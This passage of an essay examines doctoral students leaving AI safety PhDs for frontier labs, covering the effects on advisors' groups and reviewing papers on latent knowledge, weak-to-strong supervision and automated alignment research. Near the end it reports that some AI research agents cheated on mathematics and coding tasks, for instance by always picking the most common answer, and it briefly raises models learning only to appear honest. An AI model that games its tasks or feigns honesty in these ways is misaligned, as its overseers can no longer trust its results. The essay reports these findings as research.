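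For international students, the visa might be the deciding factor. A commenter on the same essay about applications said that studying in the United States is one of the easiest ways to get long-term permission to work there, particularly for junior people. A student who leaves the PhD needs another way to stay, and should arrange it with the lab before withdrawing.

### Should they join a frontier lab at all?

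The discussion so far has assumed that safety work at a frontier lab does good. Some people think it does harm, in which case staying at university would be better than leaving for a lab. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated 2024) treats this as the main argument against such jobs. The argument is that the labs are racing to build very powerful AI and most of their employees help them get there sooner, which leaves everyone less time to make it safe.

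Safety researchers can also speed up AI development. Ziegler's team worked on learning from human feedback, which made models more useful as well as easier to control, so it arguably accelerated the whole field. Chughtai raises the related problem of "safetywashing", in which a company uses safety research that does little for safety to get good publicity. He warns that researchers may not notice when this happens to their own work.

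80,000 Hours replies that jobs aimed directly at catastrophic risks probably accelerate AI less than most jobs at these companies. It guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk overall, but acknowledges that people disagree strongly about which research does. Nanda thinks work should be judged by whether it advances safety more than it advances capabilities. By that test, even research that makes models much more useful can be worth doing.

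Nanda also doubts that companies would do the same safety work anyway. When a problem appears, the standard fix is to train the model on more examples of good behaviour. He thinks this often works but would fail for deception, where a model might only learn to look honest. Better methods take time to develop, so somebody has to start before the company urgently needs them. This is the best argument for having safety researchers inside a lab, and it applies most to researchers who are free to work on problems that haven't appeared yet.

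A more general defence is that slowing AI progress could be dangerous, because the world's supply of computing power would keep growing and progress might be faster and harder to manage when it picked up again. But that argument would justify almost any work on making AI more capable, so it gives a student no particular reason to choose a safety team.

Some people say that none of this matters because the lab would just hire someone else. 80,000 Hours finds this unconvincing because the lab expected the applicant it chose to be better than the next one, and because high salaries suggest that good people are scarce. Chughtai is less sure, since far more people want these jobs than the labs can hire, and the next candidate might be almost as good.

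If Chughtai is right, the student would do less harm at the lab but also less good, and that could change the result of the break-even model. If the next candidate would do the job 80 per cent as well, the student contributes only the remaining 20 per cent. Suppose also that nobody else would have done the student's doctoral research, and that it is worth half as much as the full lab job. Then *f* is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the student should stay in the PhD. This somewhat overstates the case for staying, because the candidate who missed out would presumably do something useful elsewhere. Still, a student with an unusual project has a better reason to finish than one whose thesis resembles what a dozen people at the lab are already doing.

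Staying at university doesn't fully avoid the objection either. Labs can use alignment methods that academics publish, and a student who finishes and then joins a lab has only postponed the problem. Students who find the objection convincing can leave for the government institutes, non-profits and academic groups that 80,000 Hours suggests, as Lawrence Chan did when he moved from Berkeley to METR. The same break-even calculation applies, with the value of a year at the alternative employer in place of a year at the lab.

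## What happens to an advisor's group?

When a third-year student leaves, the advisor loses most of the research that student would have done in the group, because doctoral students usually do their best work late in the degree. A group of six can probably absorb one such loss, but two in the same year would hurt much more. If the advisor leaves, every student in the group may have to look for a new supervisor. Nobody seems to have measured what happens to a group after a student leaves early for a safety team, so the evidence comes from how groups work and from studies of other kinds of departure.

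### How a group depends on its senior students

A professor teaches, raises money, sits on committees and advises several students. That leaves little time for running experiments, so the students run most of them. *Tensor Trust*, the study of prompt injection, is typical. Toyer was in his sixth year at Berkeley when it appeared, and Watkins, the second author, was in her fifth. Four professors were among their co-authors.

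Senior students also do much of the teaching. Gleave counts them among the people whose judgement a newcomer can learn from. The advisor may see a first-year student for an hour a week, but a senior student at the next desk can explain what the advisor's comments meant, why a training run failed, and which published result is hard to reproduce.

A student who has spent two years on a project may be the only person who knows which code and which version of the data produced each result. The project may also be part of a grant for which the professor promised certain results by certain dates, counting on that student to produce them.

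The best evidence that students matter this much to research output is *Skilled Immigration and Innovation* (Stuen, Mobarak and Maskus, 2012), which covers 2,300 American science and engineering departments from 1973 to 1998. Good departments attract both students and publications, so comparing large departments with small ones would prove little. The study instead used economic and policy shocks in students' home countries, which changed how many students reached particular departments for reasons unrelated to the departments' research. Foreign and American doctoral students both contributed significantly to their departments' research, and by similar amounts. The study looks only at the number of students in a department, so it can't show whether losing an experienced student is worse than admitting one fewer.

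### When a student leaves in the third or fourth year

Some simple arithmetic suggests that it is worse. Suppose a student does 20 per cent as much research in the first year as an experienced student does, 50 per cent in the second, 80 per cent in the third and 100 per cent after that. Over the five and a half years that Berkeley's EECS department aims for, this comes to

0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 4 years of experienced work.

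A student who leaves after two and a half years has done only 1.1 of those four years of work, so the group loses 73 per cent of the work although only 55 per cent of the time remained. A replacement who starts six months later makes up part of the loss by the time the first student would have graduated.

| Student leaves after | Work lost (years) | Done by the replacement by then | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
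| 2.5 years | 2.90 | 1.10 | 1.80 |
| 3.5 years | 2.00 | 0.45 | 1.55 |
| 4.5 years | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

For a group of six students spread evenly over the degree, a net loss of 1.8 years is about 14 per cent of what the group would have done in those three years. For a group of three, it is just over a quarter. I guessed the percentages for each year, and the calculation ignores the help a senior student gives to others and any work the student finishes after leaving. In any group whose students improve with time, the loss should be smaller if a student leaves later, but a replacement should also have less time to make up for it.

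Even after an advisor fills a departing student's place, the new student also needs years to reach the same stage. Jenner joined Google DeepMind in February 2025. A student admitted to Berkeley that spring would have started in the autumn and would not reach the stage at which he left until early 2028. CHAI lists a student who began in autumn 2025, though nothing connects that admission with Jenner's departure.

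When a student leaves, the advisor can hire a postdoc, give the project to a student who already has one, or drop it. Professors can't reassign a colleague's students the way a company can move people between teams. According to the Chinese technology site ifanr, in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), the Financial Times found that Google had reassigned most of the original authors of its protein-structure system, AlphaFold, within a year.

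Money is usually the smaller problem. When a student on a research assistantship leaves, the unspent salary stays in the grant and the advisor can spend it on someone else. The US National Science Foundation allows most grants a one-time extension of up to a year, without extra funds. But a personal fellowship normally leaves with the student. Jenner and Treutlein both had one, so the group would have to pay the salary and other costs of a successor who didn't.

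Berkeley students whose advisors are short of money usually fall back on teaching jobs. Those may also become scarcer, because the university will probably need fewer teaching assistants as undergraduate numbers fall. It expected 851 computer science graduates in 2025–26 but only about 350 in 2027, according to figures from the EECS chair, Jelani Nelson, in a Daily Californian post reproduced by Gondola.

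### What the advisor gets back

The advisor still shares credit for work the student has already done. Jenner's paper with Russell on using AI to write programs appeared at ICLR in spring 2025, after Jenner had started at Google DeepMind. A project close to submission may therefore survive a departure almost intact, but a half-finished one probably won't unless another student knows it well. A new employer can also limit the time a former student has for old projects. There are no published figures on how often students who leave early finish them.

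A former student at a lab can host interns, suggest which safety problems come up in practice, and recommend the group's graduates. This helps the students who remain, but it may also lead more of them to leave. Russell advised Emmons, Jenner and Lauffer, who all went to Google DeepMind. Lauffer finished the PhD before joining, so a group with contacts at a company doesn't necessarily lose its students early.

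Good jobs for former students should also attract applicants. Hoffmann told Sternlicht that applications to Chicago's computer science PhD had risen by about 12 per cent in a few years, enough to put pressure on the department to hire more faculty. Strong departments are therefore unlikely to run out of applicants, but they can't recruit someone who already has three years' experience of the group's projects.

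### What advisors say

The advisors of Burns, Jenner and Treutlein don't seem to have commented publicly on their leaving. The Berkeley faculty who have spoken about departures were talking about other professors leaving. Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor, said that faculty departures had risen sharply in 2026 and that the knock-on effects were much more serious than most people realised. His remarks come from 张's Chinese summary of a July 2026 article in The Information, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, was mainly worried about the West's ability to compete in open-source AI.

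The clearest statement at Stanford comes from Sarah Soule, dean of the Graduate School of Business, who worries about losing faculty to the labs, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Two of the school's professors, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones, are away this academic year.

Hoffmann is the only professor quoted here who discusses a student leaving before finishing the degree. After describing the student who dropped out for ByteDance, he said that when students can get the job they want, "there's no reason to force them to keep going". This is a sensible view of what the student needs, and close to Nanda's, but it doesn't address what the group loses. Hoffmann may think the group loses little, or that a student doesn't owe it three more years, which is a good argument.

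Others feel they cannot compete with industry. Larry Birnbaum of Northwestern was recruiting a promising researcher when Google invited the same person to meet Sergey Brin and Sundar Pichai. "How are we going to compete with that?" Birnbaum asked. The professors Sternlicht interviewed disagreed about whether such offers amount to a brain drain. Those who thought so pointed out that academic departments also train the next generation of PhD students. A group can lose its ability to train students before it starts publishing less, since papers already under way keep appearing for a year or more.

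### When the advisor leaves

Students can't stay in Berkeley's EECS programme without a research advisor, so losing an advisor affects a group more than losing a student. Anca Dragan, who co-advised Lawrence Chan with Russell, went to Google DeepMind to lead its work on AI safety and alignment. ifanr reported that she wanted the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research needs. Nelson has been on leave at Anthropic since July 2026. A few months earlier, he was giving out graduation figures as department chair.

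The Atlantic counted at least 22 professors in 2026 who had left or taken leave. According to ifanr, it also made a rough count of current and former professors at four leading AI companies and found more than 80. The second figure includes people who moved in earlier years, so it isn't a yearly rate. Neither figure shows how many doctoral students those professors were advising.

No public account explains what happened to Dragan's or Nelson's students. A professor on leave can often keep advising, and some do it well from a company office. But a full-time job makes it harder to find an hour a week for a student, and the professor may be unable to discuss their work at the company. Chan, however, had already started at METR in January 2023, about a year before Dragan took the Google DeepMind post.

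Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford joined Meta's superintelligence lab in July 2026, and it was unclear at the time whether he would keep teaching or go on full leave, according to 张. One of the doctoral students he advised had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open-source model. A student that far along might manage without much supervision, while a second-year student would probably need a new advisor.

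Gonzalez described a healthy cycle in which academics go to industry, learn things there and bring them back to the classroom, but he expects most colleagues now on sabbatical at AI labs to stay. He said he would find it very hard to give up a company's resources and return to working with graduate students who have little equipment. Akcigit and colleagues also found that most researchers who moved to industry stayed there. But their data cover all academic movers up to 2021, and professors with a tenured job waiting might return more often.

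### What studies of departures found

The closest evidence on students who lose good professors comes from Germany in the 1930s. In *Quality Matters* (2010), the economist Fabian Waldinger studied mathematics PhD students there after the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome professors. Some departments lost many of their best mathematicians and others lost none, for reasons unrelated to their students' performance, so Waldinger could estimate how faculty quality affected students. An increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality raised the chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of later becoming a full professor by 10 points.

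Those effects are large, but the setting was extreme. The dismissed professors couldn't advise by video call, and their departments were being purged at the same time. The study is good evidence that a doctoral student's career depends on who teaches them, but much weaker evidence about how students fare when their advisor spends two years at Anthropic.

For *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin identified 221 AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018, including some who kept a part-time university post. Students from universities that had lost more AI professors founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant for tenured professors, deep-learning specialists and professors at top universities, groups that include most of the people now leaving Berkeley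 and Stanford.

Professors choose when to leave, so a university in decline might lose both its professors and its entrepreneurs. Gofman and Jin checked for shocks to the city or university and concluded they were unlikely to explain the result. They think the students learned less about AI. Founding a company is an odd measure of a doctoral education, though, and a group could produce fewer start-ups without doing worse research.

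Studying unexpected deaths avoids the problem that people choose whether to leave. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang followed the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted publications fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The decline depended more on whether they had worked on similar ideas to the scientist who died than on whether they had worked in the same place, which suggests that losing the scientist's ideas hurt their work more than losing daily contact.

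In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the deaths of 452 star scientists. After a death, collaborators published much less in the scientist's field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8 per cent more in it. Other groups may therefore fill the gap in the field, but this does not help the group that lost its leader.

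Losing a third-year student could hurt an advisor's group less or more than losing a star scientist hurts the star's collaborators. The student has fewer ideas and less influence, can still answer questions about the code from a new job, and is easier to replace because the advisor can admit another student. But an advisor's output consists largely of students' work, whereas a star's collaborators mostly had projects of their own. The 5 to 8 per cent figure is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for a group's loss when a student leaves early.

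### What universities can do

Universities can't match the labs' salaries. Raising the pay of six Stanford students from the $58,460 minimum to $174,000, the bottom of Google DeepMind's advertised range for safety engineers, would cost about $693,000 a year before tuition or benefits. The gap is far larger at the top of the market. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher.

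Joint appointments let a professor work for a company while still teaching and advising. Before ChatGPT, many leading corporate labs allowed established academics to keep at least a part-time university post. Anasse Bari of New York University told Sternlicht that such arrangements had declined because companies were offering millions of dollars for full-time commitment, but other professors had noticed no difference. A part-time advisor is better for students than none, but nobody appears to have compared their results with those of students whose advisor stayed or left completely.

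Shared computing would reduce one reason for leaving. The largest academic computing commitment in US history is a ten-year, $457 million National Science Foundation facility at the University of Texas at Austin. *Building the AI-Forward Research University* (Kothari, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a big cloud company now spends about that much in a few weeks. The commitment averages $45.7 million a year, which would support about 250 people at the $15,000 a month that each Anthropic fellow gets for computing and other research costs, but the facility has to serve researchers across the country. It could help a student who needs more GPUs for experiments on open models, but not one who wants to test a model before release.

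Companies can also pay for research inside universities, as Google does at Chicago. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who has promised never to work for a big technology company, says in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) that he would be open to lab money that came through a third party, given the uncertainty over federal science funding. Money that reaches the group this way can keep a student in the PhD. A fellowship with a mentor at the company, like Anthropic's, might instead lead the student to leave, because it also introduces them to an employer.

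The easiest response for an advisor is to help students finish the PhD after they have taken the job. The advisor can agree early on which papers will make up the dissertation, keep reading drafts, and support readmission if the student has withdrawn. This does little for the group's next project, but it preserves the working relationship and gives the student a reason to complete the unfinished papers. It is most realistic for a student with a few months left. A student who leaves after two and a half years still has most of a dissertation to write, and advisors may reasonably prefer to spend their time on the students who stayed.

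## What does academic safety research lose and gain?

If Burns, Treutlein and Jenner had stayed at Berkeley, there would probably be slightly more open safety research today, and perhaps one more professor to supervise it in the 2030s. There would also be slightly less research on the largest models. It is less clear that leaving early has changed what people study, since Jenner worked on much the same problems after he moved. These effects are small so far because few students are known to have left early. They would matter much more if half of all safety students did so, as half of the students who started at CHAI in 2022 did.

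Burns's work is the most detailed example of the trade-off. He released a major paper at Berkeley in December 2022 and another at OpenAI a year later. Both were about getting correct answers from an AI system when people can't check them.

### Burns's work at Berkeley

A language model can output something false, for example by reproducing a common human mistake, even when its internal activity contains the information needed to answer correctly. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read the right answer from that activity without using answers that people had already marked as true or false.

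Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. The researchers run both through the model and record its activations, the numbers that the network computes along the way. They adjust these numbers to remove the difference that comes merely from the words "yes" and "no". They then train a probe, a simple formula that converts a statement's activations into a probability that the statement is true. If the probe gives the yes statement a probability *p* and the no statement a probability *q*, training minimises

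(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)²,

averaged over all the questions. The expression (*p* + *q* − 1)² is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. Adding min(*p*, *q*)² stops the probe from simply giving every statement 50 per cent.

CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy across ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on the correct answers gave 83.7 per cent. The researchers also put a string of absurd answers in front of each question. The accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. However, a string of correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so the absurd ones may have confused that model rather than led it to give answers it internally represented as false.

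A university group could afford all of this. The models were public, and one of the larger ones, T5, has 11 billion parameters, which take up about 22 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a single large GPU. The team also released its code. But it still had some help from a lab, and thanked Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, for suggesting experiments and providing resources early on.

The most serious criticism came from Google DeepMind a year later. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can score perfectly on the CCS formula without detecting knowledge. The probe can instead detect any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter "e". If it outputs *p* = 1 and *q* = 0 for questions with the property, and *p* = 0 and *q* = 1 for the rest, both parts of the formula are zero for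 every question.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them, so the team also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the probes had instead learned to detect which word was added. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to detect her opinion. The team concluded that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent, which may not be knowledge.

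This criticism didn't depend on a lab's resources. Farquhar and colleagues used Chinchilla, an unreleased Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, but they saw similar results on public models, and the proof needs no computer. They also credited Emmons, of CHAI, with pointing out that a standard statistical technique did almost as well as CCS, reaching 70.1 per cent in the Berkeley team's own results. Their paper's last author, Rohin Shah, was another former student from Russell's centre. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) later tried to repair CCS, starting from the same problem that the method can pick up prominent features that aren't knowledge.

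### Burns's work at OpenAI

At OpenAI, Burns worked on how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Nobody can test this directly yet, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the person. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

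(accuracy with weak labels − small model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − small model's accuracy).

If the small model scores 60 per cent, and the large model scores 70 per cent when trained on the small model's labels and 80 per cent when trained on correct labels, the large model has recovered half of the 20-point gap.

On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2. The team then rewarded the large model during training for being confident in its own answers, even when they disagreed with the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent.

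The results were much worse when the models predicted which ChatGPT response people would prefer. The large model usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap. This task resembles how companies train their assistants more closely than the others the team tried. The team concluded that the standard method, learning from human feedback, would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

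The team pointed out that anyone can run this kind of experiment with any pair of models, and it released the code. But OpenAI supplied a family of GPT-4-style models that shared an architecture and training data but differed up to ten-million-fold in training compute. It also supplied private data on ChatGPT preferences. So the lab's main contribution was to show where the idea failed. A university group could have used public preference data, but it would have learned less about how well the idea works on a commercial assistant.

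| | *Discovering Latent Knowledge* | *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Berkeley, December 2022 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
| Authors | 4 | 12 |
| What the method learns from | Logical consistency, with no labels | A weaker model's labels |
| Main result | 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% from asking the model | About half the gap recovered on language tasks, and 10% on ChatGPT preferences |
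| Models | Six public models | Private models up to GPT-4 |
| Computing | Small probes on finished models | Retraining many pairs of models |
| Data | Public | Public, plus private ChatGPT data |
| Code released | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their experiment might be too optimistic. A superhuman model will probably predict what people would say very well, so it could learn to copy its supervisors' mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied GPT-2's. GPT-4 had also probably seen questions like those in the tests during its original training.

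Other researchers have criticised and extended the idea without using OpenAI's models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a mostly theoretical paper, finds that the main limits are the quality of the weak model and the training objective, and that too much training on weak labels makes the strong model copy their errors. According to *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), existing techniques leave a gap that better ones might close. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) looks for warning signs that a strong model is failing in ways its supervisor can't see. It uses only Llama models, which anyone can download.

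If Burns had stayed, his Berkeley group might have answered Google DeepMind's criticism with a better way of finding knowledge. OpenAI might have published something like *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* without him, since the paper had eleven other authors. His move therefore probably changed less than comparing the two papers suggests.

### The same idea at Anthropic

Burns returned to learning without labels after he moved to Anthropic. He co-authored *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a method that has a model label its own training data. The method searches for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others and none contradict each other, so two different answers to the same sum can't both be labelled correct.

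On tests of truthfulness and mathematics, training public Llama 3 models on these labels worked as well as training them on correct ones. On a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, it worked better than training on labels from crowdworkers. But the method fails when the right concept isn't prominent to the model. When the team invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, the method did no better than chance at predicting which poems that person would prefer. This fits Google DeepMind's criticism of CCS, that such methods find what is prominent to the model rather than what people have in mind.

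The team then ran an experiment that no university could have run. They used 5,000 comparisons labelled by the model itself to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, and compared it with one trained using Anthropic's human labels. The two scored about the same on average, but the assistant trained without human labels was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic model judged the responses, so this is weaker evidence than human judgments would be.

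A year later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported that AI agents could do much of this research. Two researchers spent seven days improving earlier weak-to-strong methods on small public models and recovered 23 per cent of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and recovered 97 per cent, for about $18,000. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that one of the agents' best methods built on CCS and recovered 93 per cent. CCS, an idea from a Berkeley student's second year, was still useful to a lab more than three years later, despite its flaws.

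Anthropic tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect that they didn't adapt the method well enough. Only a lab could have run this test. This result and the 10 per cent result on ChatGPT preferences both showed that methods which did well on easier tests were not ready for use. Together they are the best evidence here that safety research gains something from people working on frontier models.

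The low cost helps universities. The $18,000 is less than four months of a Stanford research assistant's minimum pay, and Anthropic released the code and data. If agents can run most of the experiments, a university loses less when a student who mainly runs experiments leaves. Somebody still has to decide what to measure and check that the results are real, and a PhD is supposed to teach that kind of checking. Some of the agents cheated on the mathematics and coding tasks, for instance by always choosing the most common answer.

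### Who publishes which safety research

Open safety research grew quickly in the years when these students left. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified the papers accepted at major AI conferences and found 34 on safety in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent.

If Burns, Treutlein and Jenner had stayed at a university and each written three more papers in 2025, the 2025 total would have been 0.7 per cent higher. That probably overstates the loss, because people who leave early can still publish. The count includes papers from companies and gives every paper equal weight. By this count, the open literature has kept growing despite early departures, but the count doesn't measure whether the best work is still published openly.

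The topics of safety research are harder to measure than the total amount. For the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) reviewed every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the 80 papers into nine approaches and added two that academics and non-profits were exploring but the companies had not published on. They also considered the companies' incentives to pursue each approach, regardless of past publications.

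They singled out three areas as neglected:

- model organisms of misalignment, in which researchers deliberately give a model a fault so that they can study it;
- multi-agent safety, which deals with the risks when AI systems interact;
- safety by design, which aims for systems that are safe from the start, for example with a formal proof of how they will behave.

A student who stays at a university might add the most in these areas. Lauffer's doctoral research on interacting agents is one example. But the mapping covers only published papers and is more than two years old, so the labs may have since filled some of the gaps.

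*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares research at companies and universities and finds that companies concentrate on aligning and testing models before release, and pay little attention to what happens to users and society afterwards. The paper attributes this partly to commercial incentives. Students who leave early to join alignment teams add to the research that already gets the most corporate attention. But companies have the best data on how people use their models, so a student who wanted to study harm after release could learn more inside one, if the company let them.

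Universities may have moved in the same direction for other reasons. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that over 80 per cent of collaborations were entirely within safety or entirely within ethics. *Whose Safety?* found that only 30 of 3,307 safety and ethics papers at four machine-learning conferences focused on race. Academics and company researchers both publish at these conferences, so a handful of departing students can't be the explanation for these patterns.

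Non-profits also publish safety research, alongside universities and frontier labs. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected papers from 35 labs and groups, including CHAI, Anthropic, and non-profits such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR.AI. No study has compared individual researchers' topics before and after they moved from a university to a safety team. That would be the best test of whether the move changes what they work on.

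### The case for keeping researchers in universities

Even if the number of open papers keeps growing, it may matter who writes them. Sanders and Schneier argue that universities do research out of curiosity rather than for profit, and provide independent criticism and ethical scrutiny. In the full essay, on Schneier on Security, they say universities shouldn't try to match company salaries, but should pay graduate students and postdocs more, limit the pay of star professors, and defend researchers against corporate and political interference. They also want tenure committees to reward public goods such as open-source software. As an example of AI built in the public interest, they cite Apertus, a language model from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, with open code, weights and data.

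Independent criticism is the most important of these for safety, because a lab has a financial interest in its own models appearing safe. Burns's two papers only partly support the argument. Researchers outside OpenAI did criticise its work, but the most damaging criticism of the Berkeley paper came from a company. In arguing against paying huge sums for individual stars, Sanders and Schneier also cite evidence that larger teams produce more influential papers. If they are right about teams, losing one talented student should matter less than whether the rest of the group stays together.

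In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) are more concerned about who will understand AI well enough to govern it. Lab employees use models months ahead of the public's. By their account, AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. Chandar and Frazier work at Stanford and the University of Texas, and friends and colleagues from both have left for what they call the "Silicon Tower".

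Even if labs published everything, courts, legislators and regulators would still need advisers who understand the technology and don't depend on a lab for their income. But researchers who stay at a university don't see the labs' private models, so they may be independent but not up to date.

Universities also give people time for long projects. Ruff (2026), in *From Campus to Community Part Two*, points out that major open-source software has come from people who spent years on one project at a university. Sage Weil worked on the data-storage system Ceph for years as a graduate student, and the Berkeley labs behind Spark and Ray, two widely used systems for large-scale computing, planned five years ahead. Someone who leaves after two and a half years is unlikely to finish anything similar. Safety research could benefit from such tools, but it is unknown whether any of the known early leavers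 would have built one.

### What the labs give back

The best reply to these arguments is that labs contribute to open research too. OpenAI released the code for its weak-to-strong experiments, and Anthropic released the data, baselines and testing environment from its work with AI agents. Two of Burns's co-authors on the label-free method were at New York University and George Washington University. Anthropic's fellowship trains outside researchers, and their projects use public models, so others can check the results.

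Labs can also use results sooner. Anthropic introduced the label-free method and used it to train an assistant in the same paper. A university group would have had to publish the method and hope a company tried it. But Anthropic described the training as an experiment, and nothing suggests that the assistant became a product.

Labs have a financial reason to let people publish. Sanders and Schneier cite studies in which industry research jobs that allowed publication attracted people at salaries about 20 per cent lower than similar jobs that didn't. At that discount, a company that would pay $350,000 for a researcher who can't publish could hire one who can for about $280,000.

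All of this covers only the work that a lab chooses to share. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* warns that companies increasingly keep findings internal, and in the NBER study researchers who moved to industry published far fewer papers. Joint work is also less common than the examples suggest. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that academics and company researchers write AI papers together much less often than they would if authors teamed up at random. Some gap is expected, because people tend to work with nearby colleagues, but the growth in AI research has done little to narrow it. An early leaver's new papers will therefore probably involve fewer academics than their earlier ones.

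### Replacements and future supervisors

A student who leaves makes room for another, and strong departments have plenty of applicants. Early departures therefore needn't reduce the number of doctoral students working on safety, at least in a centre like CHAI. In a general language-model group like the one Burns left, the next student might work on something other than safety.

Even with perfect replacement, the students would be less experienced on average and fewer of them would finish. Suppose that a share *s* of students leave after two and a half years, that the rest finish in five and a half, and that a new student takes each vacant place immediately. As in the earlier calculation for an advisor's group, a full PhD counts as 4 years of an experienced student's work, and the first two and a half years as only 1.1. Each place then produces

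(4 − 2.9*s*)/(5.5 − 3*s*) years of experienced work per year, and

(1 − *s*)/(5.5 − 3*s*) new PhDs per year.

| Share who leave early | Fall in doctoral research | Fall in new PhDs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (known cases among recent AI students at Berkeley) | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 2% | 5% |
| 50% (CHAI's 2022 starters) | 12% | 31% |

Early leaving reduces the supply of new PhDs more than it reduces research, because someone who leaves after two and a half years has done some research but has no doctorate. At Berkeley's known rate, both effects are tiny, and the recent fall in computer science PhD admissions would do far more damage if it lasted. At CHAI's rate the effects would be serious, but that rate is based on four students.

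The table treats students who leave as average, which they probably aren't. Burns, Jenner and Treutlein all had unusually strong records early on, so their replacements may do less research. The table also doesn't count how many people each PhD place trains. If every student left after two and a half years, each place would train more than two people in the time it now takes to train one. Safety teams might gain from that even as universities lost.

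Most of these students would not have become professors. About a third of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into academia in 2024, and many of those jobs were presumably temporary. If one in five early leavers would have become a professor, and each professor would have trained 15 PhD students over a career, the field would lose an average of three future PhDs per departure, though both the one in five and the 15 are guesses. Ruff, writing about professors who leave, estimates that each would have trained ten more people.

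That loss would come late. Jenner would probably have finished his PhD around the end of 2027. If he had then spent a year or two as a postdoc and started as a professor in 2029, his first doctoral students would have graduated in about 2035. The loss hardly matters to anyone who expects AI to do most research by then. The departure of current professors is a more urgent problem, because they already have students to supervise.

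If AI progress is slower, a shortage of academic supervisors could do lasting harm. Professors train future lab employees and also people who later work for regulators, non-profits and other universities, and who may need to criticise the labs. Mentors at companies can provide some of this training, as can mentors at non-profits, such as Hubinger, who worked with Treutlein at MATS. But a company fellowship is far shorter than a PhD, and it often leads to a job at the same company.

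## How independent is their later work?

Researchers on a lab's safety team usually have less freedom to publish, and to criticise their employer, than doctoral students at Berkeley or Stanford. Freedom to choose research questions depends more on the team or advisor than on the institution. Lab researchers can usually leave, and several left publicly in 2026.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns lab staff in general. Nobody appears to have compared people who left a PhD with colleagues who finished one. Two people who left early, Collin Burns and Josh Engels, provide a partial test. Engels left a PhD at MIT for Google DeepMind.

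| Freedom | Safety researcher at a frontier lab | Doctoral student at Berkeley or Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| To choose questions | Depends on the team's agenda and computing budget, which management can change | Depends on the advisor and on the grant that pays the salary |
| To publish | Needs the company's approval | Needs the agreement of the advisor and co-authors |
| To criticise the employer | Risks dismissal, with some legal protection | Can criticise the labs, but relies on one professor's support |
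| To leave | Other employers are hiring, but unvested equity and visas can get in the way | Can quit at any time, but may struggle to change advisors |

### Choosing the questions

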